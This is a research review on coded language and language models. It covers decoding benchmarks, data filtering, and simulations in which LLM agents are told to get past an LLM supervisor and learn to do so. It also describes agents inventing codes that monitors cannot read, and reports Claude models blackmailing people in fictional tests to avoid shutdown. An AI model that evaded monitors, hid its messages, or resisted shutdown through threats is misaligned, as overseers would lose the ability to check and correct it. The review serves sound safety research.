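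To test this, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 text plus increasing amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. They steered the models by finding the internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text and shifting it in the harmless direction as the models wrote. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the models' loss on ordinary web text, where higher loss means worse predictions.

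| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. Weak steering made it less toxic than the C4 model and left its predictions almost as good. The benefit peaked at about 10% and then shrank. Stronger steering makes the comparison less one-sided because it also damages the model's general ability. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model was still much less toxic than the C4 model on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts.

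The result also held for direct preference optimisation, a common training method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Adding 10% 4chan text lowered the ToxiGen score after this training from 38.86 to 27.45. The score barely changed with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

These were small models, with two training runs for each mixture. A bigger problem for coded language is that Li and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automated scoring service. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on their own labelled web pages, it found only 51% of the toxic ones, partly because the test included harms it wasn't designed to detect. A steered model that replaced open slurs with dog whistles could get a better score without being any less hostile.

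Developers who release a model's weights have another reason to filter its training data, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off the steering and get the more toxic version. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering the data used to train such models, so that knowledge the developers consider dangerous isn't there to recover. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and their strictest filter, a blocklist, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The version most resistant to tampering combined this filter with other safeguards. Filtering suits specialised technical knowledge better than coded words, since a user can explain a code to the model in one sentence.

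Developers can also keep the toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues tried an earlier method that labels each passage as toxic or non-toxic during pretraining and then prompts the finished model for non-toxic text. It cut the ToxiGen score to 18.99, but the score on Real Toxicity Prompts hardly changed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than just removing documents about badly behaved ones did. The paper says developers may still need to filter out especially harmful examples.

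The best way to handle coded language in training data probably depends on what the model is for. A moderation model has to recognise the codes, and Li and colleagues found that detection of toxic text kept improving as they added more toxic text. For a general chatbot, keeping pages that explain a code seems more useful than keeping thousands that merely use it, but a word-list filter removes the explanations and keeps the uses. No study has compared these options for coded text, or separated coded hostility on 4chan from open hostility. Whether coded text also teaches a model to evade moderation is a separate question.

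## Testing whether a model understands coded language

A language model can recall a coded term's meaning from its training data, infer it from the surrounding text, or look it up with a search tool. Recall fails when a term became common only after the training cutoff. Inference can handle a new term, but only if the context contains enough clues. Search works only if somebody has explained the term on a page the search engine can find. A single test score usually mixes at least two of these abilities, so it is a poor guide to how well the model will understand future coded terms.

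A test can isolate each ability by controlling what the model receives.

| Ability | What the model receives | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The term alone, with no sentence and no search tool | Invented terms, which the model can't have learned |
| Inference | A term the model can't have learned, in a real sentence | The same sentence with the term blanked out |
| Looking up | A term the model can't explain, with a search tool | The same model without the tool |

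If a model does equally well when the term is blanked out, it has understood the rest of the sentence but not the term. Recall tests should also leave out respellings such as "@b0rt!0n", because a model can read them without having seen them before.

### GPT-4 and the codes of 2022

An early test mostly measured whether GPT-4 could recall what coded terms meant. In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) gave GPT-4 the terms that Steen and colleagues had compiled in 2022 and asked what each one meant. GPT-4 explained 54 of the 68 scored terms correctly (79.4%). When asked again about the 14 it had missed, this time with an example sentence, it got 13 right, which brought the total to 98.5%.

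GPT-4 decoded all 17 of the unfamiliar respellings and all five abbreviations, but only about 60% of the emoji. It interpreted a frog emoji that stood for "fuck" as "frog", and "le dollar bean" as the Lebanese pound.

The test favored GPT-4 in several ways. Each prompt told it what kind of disguise to expect, such as a phonetic resemblance, which a moderator wouldn't know in advance. Fillies and Paschke had also revised the prompts until GPT-4 answered more than half of each class correctly, then used the same terms for the final score. Because they retried only the failures, the second round could only raise the total. They suspected that GPT-4 had learned many of the terms from press coverage in 2022 and might do worse on newer ones.

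### Pokémon names as new slang

To test whether a model can infer the meaning of slang rather than recall it, researchers need slang that the model cannot have seen. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) created some for *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*. They chose eight slang words for opioids that also have innocent meanings, such as "smack" (heroin or a blow) and "blues" (oxycodone or a kind of music). For each word, they took ten real tweets about opioids and ten about something else, and replaced the word with the name of a Pokémon, a creature in a Nintendo game series. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each of the 160 tweets by whether it referred to opioid use.

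With the original slang, the models were right 90% to 100% of the time. With the Pokémon names, average accuracy fell to 78.4%. Average recall was 0.587 and average precision 0.981. For a typical model, that means:

opioid tweets found = 0.587 × 80 ≈ 47

tweets flagged = 47 / 0.981 ≈ 47.9

false alarms = 47.9 − 47 ≈ 0.9

The models each missed about 33 of the 80 opioid tweets and raised about one false alarm. When they didn't recognise the slang, they usually labelled the tweet harmless.

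The result is good evidence that models can detect a subject through slang they have never seen. It is less clear how well they would do with real new slang. The prompt asked specifically about opioids, which made the task easier than a moderator's, because moderators have to watch for many subjects at once. The Pokémon names may have made the task harder, because the models know these names and could have mistaken a tweet about drugs for one about a game. Carpenter and colleagues didn't ask the models what the names stood for or test the tweets with the names blanked out, so the models may have ignored the names and judged the rest of each tweet.

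### The same error rates when the subject is rare

Half of the tweets in the Pokémon test were about opioids, but very few posts on a real platform are. Precision depends on this share, which statisticians call the base rate:

precision = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *r* is recall, *p* is the share of posts about the subject, and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of other posts that the model wrongly flags. Suppose one post in a thousand is about opioids. With the error rates from the test, *r* is 0.587 and *f* is 0.9/80, or about 0.011:

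precision = 0.587 × 0.001 / (0.587 × 0.001 + 0.011 × 0.999) ≈ 0.05

If 100 of 100,000 posts were about opioids, the model would find 59 of them and wrongly flag about 1,100 other posts. Only about 5% of its flags would be correct, compared with 98% in the balanced test.

This estimate is very uncertain because *f* is based on about one false alarm. If a model wrongly flags one of 80 harmless tweets, the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate runs from 0.03% to 6.8%. About 65% of its flags would be correct at the low end of that range, and fewer than 1% at the high end.

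The four models' precision ranged from 0.924 to 1.000. Their average of 0.981 is possible only if three models raised no false alarms and the fourth raised all of them, probably five or six. Even a model with no false alarms on 80 tweets could have a true false-alarm rate of 3% or more. However, the researchers chose the harmless tweets because they contained ambiguous slang. Ordinary posts about breakfast or football should cause fewer mistakes, so precision on a real platform could be much higher than 5%.

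Carpenter and colleagues also tested the models at a realistic base rate. Of 5,895 tweets from September 2022 that contained "smack", only 28 (0.5%) were about opioids. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 of them but flagged 72 tweets in all, a precision of 37.5%. GPT-5 found 25 and flagged 30 in all, a precision of 83%. These figures are more reliable than the Pokémon estimate because they rest on thousands of harmless tweets, but the models already knew the slang.

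Some of the false alarms may have been correct. The human labeller had marked 25 of Gemini's 45 as "unsure". In another part of the study, the labeller had marked a tweet that mentioned "actavis" as unrelated, but all four models flagged it. Actavis once made a codeine cough syrup, and the researchers concluded that the models were probably right.

Coded language itself can be just as rare. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, the study of Chinese-language Google Maps reviews, the researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found codes in only 19 (0.35%). They then added reviews found by searching for known codes, which raised the share to 900 in 7,744. In their detection test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.67. If the test used the whole collection, the model wrongly flagged about 6% of the uncoded reviews. At the natural rate of 0.35%, only about one flag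 in 20 would then be correct.

### Looking up new Chinese insults

A model can use search to find meanings it never learned. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compiled a lexicon of 974 Chinese neologisms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning. "Android" (安卓), for example, has become an insult for people the speaker considers poor or low-class, in contrast to owners of Apple phones.

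The test had 490 toxic sentences and 134 safe ones, all containing neologisms. Qwen3-Max, a large Chinese model, wrote an example sentence for each term in the lexicon, with instructions that only the term itself should convey the toxic meaning. This makes the test strict, because the model being tested can't rely on other insults in the sentence.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use Google. The resulting system, SeTox, picks out a term that seems unclear, searches for it, reads the results, then labels the sentence and explains its decision. The other models could not search. The table gives the percentage of toxic sentences that each system detected.

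| System | All terms | Terms Qwen2.5-7B knew | Terms it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu moderation service | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Google's Perspective API | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Tencent moderation service | 16.5 | 16.9 | 16.1 |
| Aliyun moderation service for user posts | 26.3 | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8 | 90.2 | 81.3 |
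| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| SeTox without search | 87.6 | 90.7 | 85.2 |
| SeTox with search | 92.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 |

The commercial moderation services did badly, but not always because of the neologisms. Baidu's service also flagged no toxic sentences in a separate test without neologisms, so its zero here is weak evidence of how it handles coded language. The general language models were about 93% accurate on that test, so GPT-4o's 56% here is a much clearer sign that it has trouble with new terms.

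To separate known from unknown terms, Cui and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to explain each term on its own, and people judged whether the explanation captured the new meaning. Qwen2.5-7B detected 71% of the toxic sentences with terms it knew and 52% of those with terms it didn't. With about 240 sentences in each group, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o showed almost no gap, as one would expect, because the terms were sorted by what Qwen2.5-7B knew.

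Knowing a term clearly helps, but Qwen2.5-7B still missed the insult in 29% of the sentences whose key term it knew. It also flagged about half of the sentences whose key term it couldn't explain. It may have correctly inferred some of these insults from context and guessed others, so scoring only the label can overstate a model's understanding. In one example, a version of the model without search correctly flagged a sentence containing "ice deep underground" (深井冰), which sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill", but explained the phrase as mocking somebody for being emotionally detached.

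### How much the search contributed

SeTox detected 31 percentage points more of the toxic sentences than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, but search accounts for only about 5 of those points. The trained model detected 87.6% of them without search. Search helped mainly with unknown terms, adding 9 points there and only 1 point on known terms.

Most of the improvement therefore came from training on 1,595 examples. The 484 toxic neologism sentences in the training set and the 490 in the test set add up to the 974 terms in the lexicon, which suggests that no test term appeared in training. The model may have learned to treat harmless-looking words as suspicious in general. That could produce many false alarms, and Cui and colleagues don't report how many safe sentences the version without search flagged. Judging by its accuracy, the full system flagged only about 2 of the 134 safe sentences.

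SeTox's lead over Gemini 3 Flash is too small to mean much. SeTox detected about 455 of the 490 toxic sentences and Gemini about 450, but SeTox's accuracy varied by about a point between runs. Gemini would probably also have improved with a search tool. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model is much cheaper to run than a large one, which matters to a platform checking millions of posts.

### Codes that are too new or too private to look up

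Cui and colleagues included a term in their lexicon only if the first page of Google results showed its toxic meaning. The test therefore excludes the codes for which search is most likely to fail, so the 93% applies only to codes that the public web already explains.

A search can't explain a code so new that nobody has written about its meaning. "Spring mountain philosophy" (春山学) came from China's televised Spring Festival Gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme at the expense of the group. Qwen2.5-7B, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, produced a false meaning for it. SeTox found the correct meaning, but it searched long after the broadcast, and a search that night might have found no explanation.

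Private codes are a more lasting problem, because a small group may never explain its vocabulary in public. In their study of cybercrime chat on Discord, Okatsu and colleagues checked their 100 difficult messages against Wiktionary, an online dictionary. In 73 of them, at least one term had a relevant meaning that Wiktionary didn't list. The annotators never found out what "rw" meant in the message "Lemme google rw", even though they had the channel's full history and could search the web.

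A search can also fail even when an explanation exists. The model has to pick the right words to look up, and SeTox picked out the exact term only about 75% of the time, though the phrase it chose contained the term 91% of the time. When a code is an ordinary word, such as "accountant", most results are likely to concern the ordinary meaning.

### Disguises that work by sound

Some disguises are hard for models to decode even though the clue is in the text. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real comments from the Chinese platform RedNote in which users had replaced words with similar-sounding ones. Half were offensive. The other half used the same kind of wordplay innocently, such as "I'm not Miss Li" (我不李姐) for "I don't understand", so a model couldn't succeed by flagging every pun.

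The best of seven models, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.672. It found 136 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 19 others. The test excluded comments that were unclear without their context, so a moderator would face harder cases.

Results depended heavily on what replaced the original characters. Qwen2.5-72B scored an F1 of 0.891 when users had written Latin letters, but 0.574 when they had used other Chinese characters. Letters in the middle of a Chinese sentence make it obvious that something is missing, whereas a substitute character can produce a sentence that makes sense. One comment (大厦避风了) literally means that a building is sheltered from the wind, but read aloud with slightly different tones, it means that some idiot has gone crazy. The scores for numerals and mixed disguises are less reliable, because the collection contains only 13 offensive examples of the first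 and 18 of the second.

When Guo and colleagues prompted five models to reason step by step, all five found fewer offensive comments. GPT-4o's total fell from 109 to 93. In its reasoning about the building comment, it analyzed the literal sentence, wrote that there were no homophones, and concluded that the comment was harmless. However, the two models trained to reason before answering had the highest F1 scores, though only narrowly, so reasoning doesn't always hurt performance.

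When the researchers gave GPT-4o each comment together with its pinyin, without tone marks, it found 125 offensive comments instead of 109, with nine false alarms instead of six. Without tones, the "building" and "idiot" readings are both spelled "da sha bi feng le". This modest gain suggests that the model had learned the insult but had failed to connect it with the sound of the characters.

The Google Maps study provides a way to check whether a model gets any information from a code. It had models predict a review's star rating from its text with the code left in, blanked out, or replaced by its meaning. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

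| Model | Code left in | Code blanked out | Code replaced by its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.27 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did as well with the codes as with their meanings, and much worse with blanks in their place, so it evidently understood many of them. GPT-5-mini did no better with the codes than with blanks, even though it did better with the meanings. The codes seem to have misled the two small models, which did better with blanks. The smaller differences may be noise, because the study doesn't test their statistical significance. The most common code, a cute spelling of a grammatical particle, also doesn't indicate whether the food was good.

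### Ordinary words with a second meaning

Okatsu and colleagues' English results help separate recall from inference. A model given a message alone has to rely mostly on what it learned in training. In that condition, GPT-OSS-120B answered 37 of 100 correctly, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B answered 33. Adding the 40 surrounding messages gave the larger model 21 more correct answers and the smaller one only 8. With those messages, the larger model's lead came mostly from using the conversation better.

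The models could sometimes read altered spellings such as "m3th0d" when they had enough context. They had more trouble with coded phrases that also made literal sense. In one case, a model mistook a coded reference to child sexual abuse material for a remark about a video of pizza. A model that misreads a phrase this way has no reason to look it up, because nothing in the sentence looks unfamiliar.

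A model may know what young people's slang means without recognising that it can hurt somebody. The four models that Mehta and Giunchiglia tested could explain most of the expressions but recognised fewer than half of the harmful uses. They recognised 66% to 76% of direct attacks, but only 38% to 49% of masked ones, such as "is it acoustic", a taunt that plays on "autistic". For expressions that had become harmful over time, the figure was 32% to 42%.

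The prompts gave the models each expression without a conversation, so these scores mostly reflect recall. This is an unfair test of a phrase such as "let him cook", whose meaning depends on who says it and when. There is also reason to be cautious about the young participants' near-perfect scores because, according to 404 Media, Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, recruited 24 friends to create the set of phrases.

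### Which disguises remain hard

Altered spellings, Latin letters in Chinese text and widely documented codes are now fairly easy for language models. Four kinds of disguise remain hard:

- near-homophones written in ordinary Chinese characters
- everyday words with a second meaning
- abbreviations that only one community uses
- remarks that are hostile only in a particular situation

Emoji may belong on this list too. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of only 0.42 at identifying emoji codes in the Google Maps reviews, but there were just 48 examples.

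Better models will probably help more with some kinds of coded language than with others. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies with stronger ones. A stronger model could decipher near-homophones, because the text preserves the sound and the insult is usually a common one. It could also decipher double meanings when the conversation contains enough clues. But better reasoning won't help a model work out what "rw" means if neither the conversation nor the web explains it. For private codes like this, a moderator needs either a community member who can explain them or a model that can indicate when it can't interpret a term.

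## Testing whether a model has learned to evade moderation

A model may know what "unalive" means without ever using the word to get past a moderator. Tests of whether a model has learned to evade moderation need to address four questions separately.

| Question | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can it recognise codes? | Show it coded posts and ask what they mean | Whether it can write them |
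| Can it produce them on request? | Ask for a coded version of a plain sentence | Whether it can find another code when that one fails |
| Can it adapt them when told that a moderator is present? | Give it a message to deliver and report each violation | Whether it would try without instructions |
| Does it use them unasked? | Give it an ordinary task on a moderated platform | Whether it is avoiding the moderator or copying the platform's style |

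Models already score high at recognizing well-known codes, but this is not evidence that they have learned to evade moderation, since a moderation model needs the same skill. How well a model recognizes such language also doesn't always predict how likely it is to produce it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on differently filtered corpora. Removing either toxic or low-quality pages made a model worse at identifying toxic text, but removing toxic pages made it less likely to write such text, while removing low-quality pages made it more likely to.

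A model can even fail to recognise toxic text that it wrote itself. Qwen3-Max wrote the toxic sentences for Cui and colleagues' test of Chinese neologisms, but missed 14% of them when used as a classifier, probably because it was given the neologisms' meanings only for the writing task.

Coded language that a model uses without being asked is also hard to interpret. A chatbot that puts "unalive" in a TikTok caption may just be writing the way people usually write captions. Evasion is a better explanation if the model uses the word more often when a moderator is present.

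### Agents under orders to evade

Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from two simulations in which language models play both the users and the moderator. *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played the "participants", who tried to exchange forbidden information, and GPT-3.5 played the "supervisor". The supervisor applied a keyword filter, then judged the messages that passed. When it found a violation, it gave its reasons, and the participants used the record of past violations to write themselves new instructions. After a conversation that got past the supervisor, the participants compared what each had understood and revised their instructions. Everything the agents learned was stored in notes that the program added to their prompts, and the models' weights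 never changed.

The researchers used three scenarios. In the first, a guessing game, two agents each had to convey a number between 1 and 100 while the supervisor banned all talk of numbers. In the second, an illegal pet trade, a buyer had to name an animal and a seller had to give a time, a place and the people involved. The researchers had planned to simulate drug dealing but chose pets because of GPT's usage policies. In the third, four agents argued on a forum about releasing treated nuclear wastewater into the sea, and the supervisor deleted offending posts without ending the discussion.

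The agents got past the supervisor more often as the rounds went on, and GPT-4 improved faster than GPT-3.5. In the guessing game, GPT-4's conversations were as long by round 7 as GPT-3.5's were by round 17. In the pet trade, GPT-4 avoided the supervisor fairly reliably from about round 10, and GPT-3.5 did so from about round 25. The forum agents had to get ten posts accepted. In the first round, GPT-4 needed 27 attempts and GPT-3.5 needed 102. The averages later fell to 11.68 and 26.68.

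The agents got past the supervisor more easily than they conveyed their message. In the pet trade, they usually conveyed all four items, none, or only the seller's three. In the last case, the missing item was the animal, the one most closely related to the ban.

Another weakness of the guessing game is that an agent could come close to one of the numbers without understanding anything. The numbers to guess were 58 and 32, and the score depended on how close each guess came. An agent that understood nothing and guessed 50 would have been only 8 away from 58. Cai and colleagues noticed that agents guessed 58 more accurately than 32 and suggest that a number near the middle is easier to hint at, but default guesses near the middle would produce the same pattern.

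### Longer conversations and a user study

*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this weakness by randomly drawing new information for each round. Each agent in the number game now had a four-digit password. In the pet trade, the buyer conveyed an animal and a currency, and the seller a time and a place. A conversation lasted five turns unless the supervisor, now GPT-4o-mini, stopped it. Each of four models went through 15 trials of 50 rounds.

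The researchers also changed how the agents revised their wording. Each agent now had a pool of up to 20 written strategies. The program favoured strategies that had often worked, but gave a bonus to those it had rarely tried. It also had the model combine old strategies or write new ones based on recent violations. This method borrows from genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by selecting, mixing and altering candidates. In a comparison, agents that rewrote all their strategies at once sometimes did slightly better during the first 35 rounds, but did worse after that.

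The table gives the total number of turns each model completed and its word variety, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Model | Turns, password game | Turns, pet trade | Word variety, password game | Word variety, pet trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 136.2 | 0.484 | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.5 | 74.4 | 0.354 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 59.7 | 65.2 | 0.247 | 0.338 |
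| Qwen-Turbo | 50.8 | 50.5 | 0.518 | 0.461 |

These totals are probably for one trial of 50 rounds, which would make the maximum 250 turns. On that basis, GPT-4o completed about a third of the possible turns in the password game and just over half in the pet trade, while Qwen-Turbo completed about one turn per round. But Qwen-Turbo had the most varied vocabulary in the password game, so varied wording is a poor sign of successful evasion.

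Accuracy was the share of the information that the agents recovered, but only if the conversation lasted all five turns:

accuracy = *C* × (*a* + *b*) / 2

Here *C* is 1 for a completed conversation and 0 otherwise, and *a* and *b* are the shares that the two agents recovered. If one agent gets two of four digits right and the other gets one, the round scores (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375. If the supervisor stops the same conversation in the last turn, the round scores 0.

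Turns and accuracy both rose over the rounds, which Cai and colleagues interpret as agents learning to balance evasion with clarity. But accuracy rises whenever more conversations survive, even if the agents understand one another no better. Measuring accuracy only in completed conversations would be a fairer test. Random guessing also helps more in the pet trade than in the password game. A guess has a one-in-ten chance of matching a password digit, but a one-in-three chance of matching the time or place of a trade if the agent knows the options. This may partly explain why accuracy was noticeably higher in the pet trade. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the results fluctuated. For example, DeepSeek V2 overtook GPT-4o on accuracy near the end of the pet trade.

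Forty people then rated a sample of the conversations, which were in Chinese. Each person read five from each scenario and gave scores from 1 to 5 for how clear the surface meaning was, how easily they grasped the hidden one, how realistic the conversation was, how well it avoided detection, and whether people would really use such strategies. Most averages were 3.4 or higher. The password conversations tended to score better for realism and avoiding detection, perhaps because some of the euphemisms in the pet-trade conversations seemed forced.

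This is modest evidence that people can follow the disguised messages. The sample included only successful GPT-4o conversations, and the raters knew beforehand that the conversations came from a moderated setting. The raters also assessed their own understanding, and Okatsu and colleagues' Discord study showed that people judge this badly.

Neither simulation shows whether models would evade moderation without being told to, because the agents were instructed to evade it and would have failed their task by writing plainly or refusing. The later study, for example, used a prompt for strategies that "enhance evasion while maintaining natural communication".

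The simulations can't show that the ability came from coded posts in the pretraining data either. The agents had a goal, a record of their mistakes and a general skill with metaphor, which may be enough for a model to evade moderation even if it has never seen algospeak. Their wording didn't resemble algospeak much, as they relied on analogies and indirect descriptions and rarely invented code words. Cai and colleagues suspect that later training pushes commercial models towards mainstream language, and that the models' training data may contain too few examples of how subcultures hide meanings.

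### Codes invented to save space

Agents can also develop unreadable messages when there is no moderator to avoid. *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents a cooperative task in which only one agent could see a fictional alien's symptoms and only the other knew the treatments. Each character they sent used up one second of the time they had to save the alien. Messages were limited to a total of either 2,000 or 150 characters per round, and some pairs could also discuss their performance between rounds without a limit. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each played ten games of 15 rounds in every setting.

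Messages moved furthest from English when the pairs had both the tight limit and the discussions. One pair used "@L12gA" as shorthand for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left. Average perplexity, which measures how poorly an English language model predicts a text, was about 1,700 for these pairs and 320 for pairs with the loose limit and no discussions.

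Abbreviation alone would also raise perplexity, so the researchers tested whether agents could write and read combinations that had never come up in their games. They often could, which suggests that the codes had rules and weren't just lists of abbreviations. However, most pairs with the tight limit failed at the task more often than they succeeded.

Two weaker open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, didn't develop codes. But when Llama replaced one member of a Sonnet pair that already had a code, it learned to use the code to some extent from the record of earlier rounds. A model that uses a code therefore may not be able to invent one.

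A monitor who saw "@L12gA" could reasonably suspect concealment, but the agents were only saving characters. Opaque wording is therefore weak evidence of evasion without a comparison. The simulations by Cai and colleagues have no version in which agents must avoid the same words but face no supervisor. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also mention that, whatever the corpus contains, a model may learn to disguise its own text if training penalises what it writes openly.

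### A general habit or just vocabulary

The argument that coded text teaches a general habit begins with how pretraining works. A model predicts captions better if it learns that "seggs" often replaces "sex" and "unalive" often replaces "kill". It could memorise each pair, but it would predict unfamiliar substitutions better if it learned that people on moderated platforms alter the words for risky subjects.

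The corpus also contains news articles and advice posts that explain this practice and the reasons for it. Models can apply statements from their training data in different situations, an effect that *Alignment Pretraining* calls out-of-context learning. A model that had learned the general practice might on its own disguise a newly forbidden word, even if no person had ever disguised that word.

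Coded text may teach a model only vocabulary, because the training corpus shows little of the moderation itself. A post containing "unalive" usually doesn't mention a moderator or a penalty. Many of the posts that moderators removed never reached the corpus, so the model can't compare the coded words that worked with those that failed. It mostly encounters "unalive" in places where "kill" would also fit, which is how it learns any synonym. Some writers, like the schoolchildren who used the word in essays, weren't avoiding a moderator. Word-list filters may also have removed pages that explain the codes.

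If the model did learn that TikTok users evade moderators, that knowledge would help it imitate a TikTok user, but wouldn't necessarily affect what it does as an assistant.

Both arguments predict that a model will have learned the word "unalive", but their predictions differ for words that nobody has disguised before. If a platform bans the word "umbrella", a model that has learned only vocabulary will have no substitute and won't tend to look for one unless asked. A model that has learned the habit of disguising banned words would start disguising "umbrella" without being asked.

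### Experiments that changed the training text

Several groups have changed a model's training text and measured how it behaved afterwards, though none of them studied coded language. *Alignment Pretraining* reports the most direct test. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One corpus was ordinary web text, and another had most discussion of AI removed. Two more added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one of these corpora and well in the other.

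The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Some scenarios had matching synthetic documents, while others, based on a textbook, had none. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any later training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
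| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

A corpus full of evasion is most like the one about badly behaved AI, since both contain many examples of unwanted behaviour. Training on the examples of bad AI behaviour raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% in matching scenarios and not at all in others. Both rates are close to the 50% expected from random choice. After the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the model trained on the bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. These results favour the vocabulary argument. However, the documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect even in scenarios they didn't cover, so training text can sometimes shape behaviour more generally.

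The effect may not extend to realistic tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers added them during midtraining, which falls between pretraining and later training. The documents shifted the model's multiple-choice answers in the expected direction, but less than in the original study. In more realistic chats and agent tasks, models trained on good examples did not differ consistently from those trained on bad ones.

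Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, got more lasting effects. In tests with fictional dilemmas, some Claude models had blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to expectations about AI that the models had learned in pretraining and fell back on in situations that safety training hadn't covered. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI that weren't specifically about blackmail, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

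Claude also behaved worse in one of these tests when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Behaviour learned from text may therefore depend on which character the model is playing. If so, a model could evade moderators when writing as a TikTok user but not as an assistant.

Training text can also affect what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models synthetic documents about their intended values and conduct. Models that received different documents could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning.

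*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined how easily later training can undo such effects. In its fictional world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter based on fairness or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

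The altered model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model whether it would evade a moderator is a poor way to find out whether it does.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models followed two charter rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Their largest model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone apply them.

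A coded post shows somebody replacing a word, whereas an article about algospeak mostly describes the practice. The charter results suggest that the posts would do more than the articles to create a habit. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in fine-tuning, examples with good reasoning worked much better than examples that only showed the right action, and coded posts rarely give reasons. It isn't clear which finding would apply to algospeak.

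These experiments make it plausible that pretraining text can affect a model's default behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that algospeak teaches evasion. The documents they used were mainly about how AI systems behave or should behave, and often explained why, whereas people who post in algospeak seldom say they are avoiding anything.

### The deciding experiment

The closest study to a direct test is Li and colleagues' pretraining experiment with 4chan text, which also measured how often automatically generated attack prompts got harmful answers from the models. The 4chan text made little difference. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the model with no 4chan text and 82% of the time on the model with 10%. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. But the study didn't isolate the effect of coded language or test the models against a moderator or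 a new rule.

No known study has pretrained matched models with and without coded language and then tested them for evasion. A good one would use two versions of the same real coded posts, one unchanged and one with the plain words restored, so that the subjects and writers stayed the same. Adding articles that explain algospeak to a copy of each version would make four corpora and separate the effect of using codes from the effect of explaining them. A fifth corpus, with words shortened only to save space, would show whether unusual spelling alone has an effect.

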